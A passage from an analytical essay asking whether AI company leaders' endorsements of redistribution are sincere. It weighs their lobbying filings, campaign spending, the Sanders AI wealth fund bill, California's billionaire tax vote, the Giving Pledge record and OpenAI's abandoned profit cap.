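There is little evidence newer than the survey. Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, suspected that technology elites were growing more conservative on other issues too, but said he had no survey evidence. A writer for Pirate Wires spoke to 21 billionaires, including some founders of AI companies, about a proposed wealth tax in California. Most had left the state or were planning to, and none would speak on the record. These were informal conversations with people the writer could reach, so they are weak evidence about founders in general.

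The California proposal also shows a gap in the 2017 questions, which asked about people who make a lot of money each year. Most of a founder's wealth is in shares, and the US income tax generally doesn't apply to gains on shares until the owner sells them. A founder could support a much higher tax on million-dollar incomes and owe very little of it.

The California tax would take a one-time 5% of the assets of residents worth more than $1 billion, who would have up to five years to pay (Fortune, 2025). Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the defense company Anduril, warned that it would force founders to sell big pieces of their companies. Garry Tan, who now runs Y Combinator, where Altman's basic income project began, told the *New York Post* that it would cause "a stampede of unicorns" (startups worth over $1 billion) out of the state.

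Someone can oppose this tax and still sincerely support redistribution. A state tax is easier to escape than a national one, so they might prefer to tax the whole country. Luckey's objection is harder to satisfy because it would apply to any large wealth tax that founders have to pay in cash. Altman's 2021 plan would have collected shares instead, so founders wouldn't have had to find buyers, but their stakes in their companies would still have shrunk every year.

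Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, is an example of how someone can sincerely want to help others and still think he has little duty to pay for it. Axios reports that in May 2026 he wanted the lower-earning half of Americans to pay no federal income tax. He also said that doubling his own taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens. He may believe both, but someone has to replace the lost revenue, and it is convenient for him to think he doesn't have to.

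### If they believe their own forecasts

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI could bring growth on a scale the modern world hasn't seen, and that the central challenge was to share the gains widely. Anyone who owns part of an AI company and believes this expects to become far richer, so they may not care much about the last few billion dollars.

Suppose AI raises a company's value from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and the owners then give 20% of it to the public. Their holdings grow eightfold instead of tenfold. If every doubling of wealth matters equally to a person, a tenfold rise is worth about 3.3 doublings and an eightfold rise is worth 3, so each owner gives up about a third of a doubling. The public receives $2 trillion, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. For someone with $30,000 in savings, that is also worth about a third of a doubling. Each such person gains about as much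 as each owner loses, and there are far more of them than owners. An owner who cared even slightly about strangers would be glad to make the trade.

Abundance might also weaken the usual objection to high taxes, that they make the economy less efficient. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that if extreme abundance removes the need for efficiency, "then why focus on efficiency?"

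Owners also have selfish reasons to share. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, relays the argument that workers who lose their wages stop spending, so businesses lose customers even as they become able to produce more. Knight thinks AI leaders want a basic income to support demand and keep politics stable. The cash study gives the demand argument some support, since its participants saved little of the money.

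A leader with these motives can still be sincere. Someone who wants people to have money so that they can buy things does want them to have it, though a leader who gives only to pre-empt a law may not want that.

But demand is a poor reason for one company to act alone. If a company gives away $100 and people spend 2% of it on that company's products, it gets back $2 in sales and other sellers get the rest. A leader worried about demand should therefore prefer a tax that every company pays, such as Altman's 2021 plan or Amodei's token tax, to a voluntary gift, and should also be willing to back a tax bill when one appears.

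The forecasts also vary more than the argument assumes. According to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026), Altman expects money to still matter in ten years, while Musk has claimed that abundance will make it irrelevant by 2036. Altman therefore can't say that his shares will soon be worthless to him. If Musk says this about his own fortune, it is hard to see why he refuses to back a 5% tax on it.

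Musk could answer that his shares give him control of his companies, and that he needs control to bring the abundance about. This is probably his best reply, and it shows that the argument from abundance applies to money but not to control. AI may make goods so cheap that a billion dollars hardly matters, but votes in a company will still be scarce, so an owner who finds it easy to give up money may find it as hard as ever to give up power.

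A founder with the views that Broockman and colleagues found might sincerely offer everyone a dividend while also sincerely refusing them a vote in the company. This matters to the public because whoever keeps control can later reconsider the payments. If the founder's successor cares less about sharing, people without votes can't do much about it from inside the company.

### Whether talk can change conduct

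Some leaders may only half mean what they say. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue that announcing an ideal can help bring it about, even if the company doesn't yet live up to it. Employees start to expect the company to behave that way, and outsiders get a standard to hold it to. Companies often fall short of the ideals they announce, and critics call them hypocrites for it. But if critics punished every gap between words and deeds, companies would promise only what they were already doing.

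Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert described something similar among banks in a 2012 article, *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* The banks had adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects. They found it hard to back away from the standard after talking about it in public, and their commitment gradually deepened. The article is mainly about how people in the industry told this story, so it is better evidence of a change in attitudes than in lending.

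Altman's basic income project also supports the theory. He announced a study before he had anyone to run it, and the study took place, although it lasted three years instead of five and began more than four years late by ordinary startup standards. The announcement soon created a job for Rhodes, whose work then depended on the study going ahead. Endorsing a future tax doesn't usually create a job that depends on the tax being passed.

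Altman's move from a compulsory share tax in 2021 to a possible donation in 2026 is evidence against the idea that leaders' public statements lead them to change their conduct. If that had happened, OpenAI would have moved closer to the 2021 plan as it grew richer. Instead, the stated ideal became easier to meet.

Talk could also reduce the outside pressure that the theory relies on, as modest voluntary programs did in experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz. A speech might reduce it less than a program would, but people who think AI leaders are already on their side may not press them to do what they said.

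Employees might instead press a company to live up to its ideals, and in Silicon Valley their politics are often to the left of their employers'. This would be easier if they could complain without risking their jobs, but most of the founders in the 2017 survey wanted it to be easier to fire people and unions to have less influence.

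## Whether companies lobby for what their leaders endorse

An AI company that wants Congress to tax it can pay lobbyists to ask for the tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia already employ plenty of them. The three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). (POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.)

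What a company lobbies for is better evidence of its leaders' motives than another speech, because sincere leaders would have their lobbyists push for a workable redistributive measure even when nobody is threatening the company.

### What lobbying reports show and hide

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter. They give their total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills they lobbied on, the lobbyists' names, and which agencies and houses of Congress they contacted. The form has no box for whether they supported or opposed a bill. It also doesn't divide the spending by subject, so readers can't tell whether a bill took one phone call or three months of lobbying.

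Companies can choose to disclose which side they lobbied for. For example, congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* reports lobbying "in support of prohibitions on congressional stock trading". By contrast, OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter lists $890,000 in spending and a few general subjects, such as copyright and cybersecurity, but names no bills.

These reports miss a lot of influence. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company, so Altman can meet senators without appearing by name. Trade associations file separately and needn't disclose which member wanted what. The federal reports also leave out advertising and state-level lobbying.

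### What the companies spent

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists paid by six large technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

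The older companies still spend the most on lobbying. The table's first-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), the Revolving Door Project and Anthropic's own filing. The lobbying subjects come from that filing and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | Spending, January to March 2026 | Some of the subjects it reported |
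|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Privacy, encryption, children's online safety, AI workforce training |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, AI workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | AI in education, tax, digital trade, patents |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | Export controls, national security, energy, AI's effects on work |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, infrastructure |

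Only Microsoft's list includes tax, and a multinational company has many reasons to lobby on tax that have nothing to do with redistribution.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records, according to Quartz (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. POGO's group of three companies and Issue One's group of six both exclude Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX also lobbies as a rocket maker and military contractor, so its total would be a poor measure of its lobbying on AI.

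These sums are small for companies of this size, so the subjects of the lobbying are more informative than the totals. Anthropic's lobbying spending in the first half of 2026 was about 1% of the $350 million it committed to economic research and fellowships.

### The bills that Anthropic named

In its first-quarter lobbying report, Anthropic (2026) listed one bill about AI's broader economic effects, the Economy of the Future Commission Act. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, it added labor as a separate issue area and named two more bills, the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large employers report layoffs linked to AI.

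None of the three bills would redistribute money, but better data on layoffs could help settle later disputes about whether AI has caused a jobs crisis. If Anthropic lobbied for the layoff bill, that would count slightly in its favor, but its report doesn't show which side it took.

The second-quarter report lists no tax bill, and Anthropic didn't select the form's code for taxation in either quarter. Anthropic did report contacts with the Treasury, which handles tax policy but also deals with sanctions and foreign investment. The form doesn't match agencies to topics, so these contacts could have been about almost any topic Anthropic listed.

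That report doesn't mention Sanders's bill, but this means little because he introduced it only 12 days before the quarter ended. The report also doesn't list taxation as a subject, which is slightly more significant because a company can lobby for a tax before anyone has written a bill. But Amodei only published his call for taxes on "relevant companies" in June, and three weeks isn't long to turn an essay into a lobbying campaign.

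### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI work, so that the public would own part of only that work. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If the fund held $7 trillion, a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000 a year.

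Columbia Gorge News reported that the bill had no listed cosponsors the day after Sanders introduced it. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

People who favor redistribution can reasonably dislike this bill. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't profitable and reported Sanders's answer that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't bought. His answer is true, but it doesn't explain where the dividend would come from. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that the fund can't keep providing both money and control. Technology companies pay very small dividends, so the commission would have to sell shares to pay the public, and it would lose votes as it sold. This conflict is real, but it would develop slowly. A fund that started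 with half of a company and sold 5% of its holding every year would still own about 30% of the company after ten years.

Sanders used the leaders' own words to argue for the bill. Thomson Reuters reports that in his Senate floor remarks he cited OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and Anthropic's call for "national sovereign wealth funds". Altman was not persuaded, and Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026) observed that his own idea of public equity left out both the 50% share and the board seats.

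Google and Meta have less to be consistent with, because Hassabis and Zuckerberg never proposed a public stake.

### Altman's talks with the White House

Altman had been discussing public stakes with Trump since early 2025, and Trump publicly warmed to the idea a few days after Sanders announced his plan. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," Trump told reporters on June 5, 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for taking such stakes. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but the government still hadn't set one up by June 2026.

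OpenAI was also dealing with the government over the release of its models at the time. The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on an executive order of June 2, which created a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares appeared a month later, days after Washington had delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions.

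This timing fits the view that OpenAI was seeking protection, although the earlier talks show that Altman had the idea before the delay. He also reportedly wanted every leading American developer to give the same share. A sincere leader would want that too, because otherwise rivals could gain by holding back.

It is hard to tell how firm the proposal was. Altman said in July that the reports contained "a lot of" inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026). In October Trump said of taking a stake, "I might. Maybe I could do that," in an interview that Cameron quotes. In private talks like these, the companies can describe their position differently to each audience, so a written position on a particular bill would be better evidence.

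### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a proposed 5% tax on the state's billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Its main backer, the healthcare workers' union SEIU-UHW, expected the tax to raise $100 billion for healthcare and education. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Much of that money came from some of Silicon Valley's wealthiest executives.

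For people facing a $100 billion tax bill, the campaign was worth its cost if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by just 0.4 percentage points. The campaign also shows that public support can fall far short of what polls suggest. In a Verasight poll that June, 69% of Americans had said they wanted AI companies to hand over half of their stock.

Some opponents had motives other than protecting a fortune. Governor Gavin Newsom and the California Teachers Association were against the tax, and opponents argued that a one-time payment wouldn't fix the state's finances. Kaplow (2026) reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* that others said the tax would drive the wealthy out of California. Someone who holds either view could still support a permanent national tax.

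Support for Proposition 42 is harder to excuse on those grounds. Billionaires backed this rival measure, which aimed to ban wealth taxes in California altogether. Anyone who objected only to the design of Proposition 40 could have voted against it without making it harder to pass a better version later. Voters approved Proposition 42, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), and the union's plan to try again in 2028 now faces a much higher barrier.

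LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reported that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes. But that tax may take little from the founders Proposition 40 targeted, since most of their wealth is in unsold shares.

The $378 million is evidence about the billionaires who gave it. Altman and Amodei aren't to blame for it just because they run technology companies in San Francisco. Helping to fund Proposition 42 would count heavily against any leader who had called for taxes on great wealth.

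### Tax breaks and subsidies

OpenAI has also asked the government for money. In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax break that refunds 35% of what companies invest in American chip factories, to AI data centers, servers and parts for the electrical grid. OpenAI also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees, according to The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested*.

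Ten days later Altman wrote on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed guarantees for chip factories, so his denial covered only data centers. Senator Warren wrote to ask him when OpenAI would accept government support, and noted reports that it had committed to more than $1 trillion of spending.

The tax credit could be worth more to OpenAI than a large gift of shares would cost it. At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, a gift of 5% of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion. A 35% credit pays out that much on about $122 billion of investment, roughly an eighth of OpenAI's reported commitments. OpenAI's partners build many of its data centers and would receive much of the credit, but they might pass it on by charging OpenAI less. Taxpayers could then cover most of the cost of the shares OpenAI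 gave them.

A leader can want a subsidy and still be sincere about redistribution. OpenAI argued in the letter that investment in AI infrastructure would speed up economic growth, and Altman's 2021 plan also relied on a boom. It would also be odd to blame a company for claiming a tax break that its rivals already claim, such as the sales-tax exemptions that many states give data centers. Lobbying for a new tax break is different because the company chooses what to ask for. OpenAI asked for a specific credit, at a known rate, on money it was about to spend, but the plan for a Public Wealth Fund that it published five months later had no rate or starting date.

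### Musk's checks and the cuts of 2025

Musk had more direct power over federal spending in early 2025 than any other AI leader has had. He led the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, until May. He first aimed to cut $2 trillion, later lowered the target to $1 trillion, and fell far short of both. He also called Social Security, which sends monthly checks to retired and disabled people, "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time".

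Less than a year after leaving, he called for the federal government to send everyone checks. Even checks of $12,000 a year for each adult would cost three times his reduced target for the cuts.

These positions are compatible if, as Musk expects, AI will soon make goods so plentiful that the government can create the money for large payments without causing inflation. That hadn't happened in 2025, so he could consistently want a smaller government then and the payments later. Someone who dislikes bureaucracy might also prefer checks to programs that need many officials.

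But Musk had been predicting a universal high income since at least 2023, and he did little to prepare for it when he had the chance. The administration's cuts shrank the Internal Revenue Service, which had sent out the pandemic relief checks. When an investor suggested returning some of the savings to taxpayers as checks, Musk said he would raise it with Trump, but no checks followed. His record in government is stronger evidence for the cheap-talk reading than anything in the other leaders' records.

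### Campaign money

AI companies and their backers spent far more on the 2026 elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry. Some of these groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. Others are nonprofits that don't have to name them.

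The largest known effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose main backers include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. As of February, it planned to spend $125 million on candidates who support lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Anthropic has funded the other side of that argument. In February it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), and in July it announced another $20 million (Anthropic, 2026). Contrary to Bloomberg's headline, Anthropic says that neither donation can go toward electing candidates. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because paying for a group's educational work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

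In February Anthropic listed the policies that Public First Action would work for: transparency about AI models, a federal framework that doesn't override stronger state laws, export controls on chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it also called for outside testing of models and for the power to block dangerous ones. It mentioned growth "that lets everyone share in the prosperity", but neither announcement included a tax, a fund or a payment to the public.

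*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that the two companies joined other technology interests in spending tens of millions of dollars on California races that could affect AI regulation and data centers. The stated aims of this spending also do not include redistribution.

All these donors spent their political money on the fight over regulation. That fits the 2017 survey, in which most technology founders wanted to tax the wealthy but not to regulate business tightly. Brockman can sincerely support the Public Wealth Fund his company proposed while funding candidates who favor light regulation. But candidates who oppose rules for AI companies may well oppose taxes on them too, and a donor who cared about both issues could have asked candidates about taxes before funding them.

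Anthropic's case is different because it spent money supporting safety regulation that would bind Anthropic itself. It has also committed more money to economic research than to Public First Action. Research may be the sensible first step for a company that says it isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies, but given the sums involved, Anthropic could easily afford to do both.

### When silence counts

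A company can stay silent about a bill for many reasons. Its managers may disagree, or its lawyers may be cautious before a sale of shares. It may also worry that its support would hurt the bill, since voters who distrust AI companies could turn against a tax those companies support.

Silence in a lobbying report is especially weak evidence, because so few companies state their position there. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that 10% of committed leaders would have their companies report support for a redistribution bill, compared with 2% of uncommitted ones. If we start with a 30% chance that a leader is committed, a report that doesn't mention support lowers that chance only to about 28%, while a report that does raises it to about 68%. We should therefore look for recorded support but not make much of its absence.

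A company that says it wants redistribution but opposes a particular bill should be able to say what it would change. For example, if it objects to a 50% stake, it can name the percentage it would accept, and if it objects to government directors, it can propose non-voting shares. A company that rejects one bill after another and never proposes its own in practice opposes redistribution, even if its chief executive endorses it.

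To put its support on record, a company would name the bill and the side it takes while the vote could still go either way. The record would also have to cover lobbying by the company's trade associations. If an association opposes a tax that a member has endorsed, the member can object publicly or leave, as Apple left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over climate policy.

The House bill to tax AI tokens or revenue is a fairer test for Anthropic than the Sanders bill, because its rates are so close to Amodei's own figure that Anthropic could hardly call them extreme. Anthropic could still object to how the bill defines a token or spends the money. The House bill will also lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it. If its sponsors reintroduce it, Anthropic could list it in its next quarterly report with the words "in support".

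## How earlier promises to share or to give turned out

Nobody can yet say whether the leaders who promised shares in 2026 will deliver them, but executives and billionaires made similar promises long enough ago that we can see what became of them. In 2019 the heads of 181 big American companies promised to serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. Since 2010 more than 250 rich individuals, couples and families have promised to give away at least half of their wealth. OpenAI promised in 2019 that once its investors had earned a certain amount, a nonprofit would get the rest.

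### The Business Roundtable's statement

From 1997, the principles of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019 the association replaced them with a Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation (Business Roundtable, 2019), whose signers committed to lead their companies for the benefit of all "stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement included no amount, deadline or penalty. In that respect it is more like an AI leader's endorsement of redistribution than like a pledge of shares.

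Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School asked companies whose chief executives had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement whether their boards had approved it. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said the chief executive had signed without board approval, according to a letter from the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024), which opposes the statement because it wants companies to put shareholders first. Boards commonly vote on major decisions, so Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) took this as a sign that the chief executives didn't consider signing a major decision. Most signers' companies didn't answer, though, and they may have acted differently.

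In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) then looked for changes in company documents. For two years, through August 2021, they followed the 128 US public companies that had joined the statement. They collected more than 600 documents, including bylaws, governance guidelines and the reports that companies send shareholders before a vote. In a summary of the same title for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2022), they set out two hypotheses. Companies should have rewritten some of their rules to match the statement if it was a real commitment, and left them unchanged if it was public relations.

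Many companies revised their governance guidelines during those two years, but they generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most kept language that put shareholders first. Some shareholders proposed that their companies carry out the statement. Most of these companies replied that signing it hadn't obliged them to make such changes.

The Business Roundtable answers that there was little to change. It says the best chief executives had long run their companies this way, and that they signed because the statement better described their approach and challenged them to do more. This would explain why they didn't consult their boards or rewrite their bylaws. It also means that the public got very little from the statement, since a promise to continue a practice adds nothing unless the company was about to end it.

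We can check that defense against the companies' behavior. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) compared signers' companies with their peers and found no evidence that the signers' companies had treated stakeholders better, either before or after signing. The signers' companies broke environmental and labor laws more often, emitted more carbon and relied more on government subsidies. Roundtable companies are very large, and a company with hundreds of sites has more chances to break a law, so the comparison depends heavily on how closely the peers resemble them. Still, if the Roundtable were right, these companies should look better than their peers, and on these measures they look worse.

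*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values: Cheap Talk or Meaningful Signal?* reports more favorable results. Companies whose heads had signed were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had higher scores for environmental, social and governance performance, both in 2019 and later. Those scores depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so I would trust the record of violations more. But leaving Russia was a concrete action, and it lost some companies money.

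These findings can all be true, because signing may reflect what a company was already like without changing what it does next. Anyone hoping to receive what a company promised needs the promise to affect what the company does.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the signers to prove they meant their statement by supporting the reforms in her Accountable Capitalism Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders called the statement "empty words". Fortune (2020) reported that a year later the Roundtable had not commented on either senator's proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI also did not comment in 2026 when a reporter asked them about the House bill to tax AI tokens.

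Bebchuk and Tallarita had called reliance on corporate leaders' goodwill not only inadequate but "substantially counterproductive" in an earlier article, *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021). They worried in part that such promises would relieve the pressure for laws that actually protect workers and communities. If nobody can hold people to their commitments, Rajgopal told Columbia Business School, "then why bother with it?"

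### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The pledge has no legal force, and its administrators don't track who has given what. Musk and Zuckerberg have signed, and Altman joined in 2024.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Institute for Policy Studies, is the fullest check of the record. The institute favors higher taxes on wealth, so it had a reason to look for failure, but it published its data.

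Signers who have died are the fairest test, because they can no longer promise to give later. Of 22 in the United States, 8 had given away at least half of their wealth, while alive or through their estates. Another 13 had not, though some of their estates were still unsettled, and the review doesn't account for the remaining one. The average share given was 43%, so the typical shortfall was smaller than the failure rate suggests. Some of the review's totals are inconsistent, since it values the fortunes of all 22 at $43.4 billion but those of just 14 of them at $59 billion. The count of signers who met the pledge is probably more reliable than the dollar totals, but it is still an estimate.

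The record of living signers looks worse. Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 32 are still billionaires. They have given 17.8% on average, while their combined wealth has risen 283% since they signed, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple among the original signers, John and Laura Arnold, has given away half. They have donated about $4.8 billion and have $2.9 billion left.

That last figure is harsher than it sounds because of how Collins and colleagues calculate it:

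share given = gifts / (gifts + present wealth)

Suppose a signer with $10 billion gives away $5 billion on the first day. If the remaining $5 billion then grows by 283%, to about $19.2 billion, the formula gives 5 / 24.2, or 21%. The signer would count as far behind despite having given away half their wealth at the start.

The 57 original signers have given a great deal, an estimated $206 billion over their lifetimes. Some of that was given before 2010, and some came from people who have since died or lost their fortunes. The 32 who are still billionaires are nevertheless worth $908 billion, up from about $237 billion in 2010, a figure calculated backwards from the growth rate.

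Defenders of the signers say that giving takes time, and that a fortune can grow faster than its owner can sensibly give it away. Collins and colleagues partly agree, writing that many signers who mean to keep the promise have fallen behind because their assets are growing too fast. A rise of 283% in 15 years is about 9.4% a year, so someone with the group's average of $28 billion would have to give away about $2.6 billion a year more than they do now just to stop getting richer. Living signers also have until their deaths to keep the promise. Fortune (2025) reports that the pledge's staff also objected that the review used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations, but the review does count those gifts.

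About 80% of the $206 billion went to the givers' own private foundations. That meets the terms of the pledge, but the money may not reach anyone else for years, and the giver's family usually decides who gets it. An AI founder who promised to give away 80% of their shares could likewise keep the promise by putting them in a foundation they controlled, and the public would have no say in where the money went.

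Signing does not guarantee giving, because signers can leave. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Peter Thiel told an interviewer he had "gently encouraged" people to withdraw, and that most of the signers he had talked to regretted signing. He recalled urging Musk to withdraw. People can also give heavily without signing. George Soros never signed, and he has given away 76% of his wealth by Forbes' estimate, more than twice Buffett's share (Fortune, 2026).

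### What held Warren Buffett to his word

In 2006, four years before the Giving Pledge, Buffett set aside $36 billion in shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. The shares made up 83% of his wealth, and most were for the Gates Foundation. He planned to give the foundation 5% of the remaining earmarked shares each year. He kept this up, and his gifts to all causes have passed $60 billion.

Under that rule, a donor gives away 5% of the shares in the first year, 4.75% in the second and a little less each year after, which adds up to about 60% after 18 years. The gifts didn't shrink in dollars because Berkshire's shares rose, and that rise is a large part of why the scheme worked. A promise of a fixed sum would have become trivial for Buffett.

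Buffett had also made it hard to stop quietly, because he had called the commitment irrevocable for his lifetime in a public letter, and everyone knew when the next gift was due. Collins and colleagues describe an unusual condition he set, which required the foundation to spend each year's gift in full by the following year, on top of the 5% of its assets that it had to pay out by law. The money therefore couldn't pile up as it has in other foundations.

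In 2024 Warren Buffett changed a part of his giving plan that he had not made binding. He announced that the Gates Foundation would get nothing more after his death, and that a charitable trust run by his children would distribute what was left of his fortune.

Chuck Feeney, who made his money from duty-free shops, is the only one of the 22 dead signers who gave away everything, about $8 billion. He had moved nearly all his business holdings to a foundation in 1984, long before he signed, so by then he had little left that he could have decided to keep.

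### OpenAI's promise to cap its profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing, which donors were unlikely to provide, so it set up a company that could take investors' money. To stay true to its mission, OpenAI (2019) promised to cap what investors and employees could earn and give the nonprofit everything above the cap. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

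In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, the cap on a $10 million investment would apply only once the investment had returned $1 billion. If it went on to return $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. If it returned $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing.

This was probably the closest that any large AI company has come to a windfall clause. It took effect only if AI made an enormous amount of money, and the nonprofit would then get nearly all the money beyond that amount. Greg Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world", as quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

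The announcement also left OpenAI room to change its plans. OpenAI said it was "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but that it might update how it carried the mission out as the world changed. The caps were set in agreements between OpenAI and its investors. If both sides wanted to drop them, the people who stood to benefit from the caps had no say.

The limits were also looser than the 100x figure suggests. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated them with each investor. OpenAI also reportedly agreed in 2023 to raise them by 20% a year starting in 2025, a change it had not acknowledged. If the increase applied to the investor in TechCrunch's example, the $1 billion cap would rise to about $6.2 billion after ten years. An investment below its cap that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach it.

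OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would abandon the caps. Altman said they had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. Now that there were many strong competitors, he preferred a normal company in which everyone held stock. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's unusual structure.

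The explanation about competition is weaker than it looks. If rivals keep OpenAI's profits modest, no investor will ever reach the cap, so it costs them nothing. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* argues that investors wouldn't fight a cap they never expected to reach. But they did seem to care. According to the same article, OpenAI had reportedly made a binding commitment to investors in its last two funding rounds, who could take back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if it didn't change its structure in time.

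### What the nonprofit got instead

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received ordinary shares amounting to 26% of the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, this stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that all of these shareholders now hold equity that can grow in value without limit.

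The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The foundation gets more shares the further the price is above that mark. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but doesn't give a number, so outsiders can't value it.

Whether the public's claim grew or shrank depends on how well OpenAI does. The table compares the two arrangements using an invented total of $1 trillion for all the caps. It leaves out the warrant and any new shares OpenAI issues.

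| What OpenAI eventually earns for all its owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

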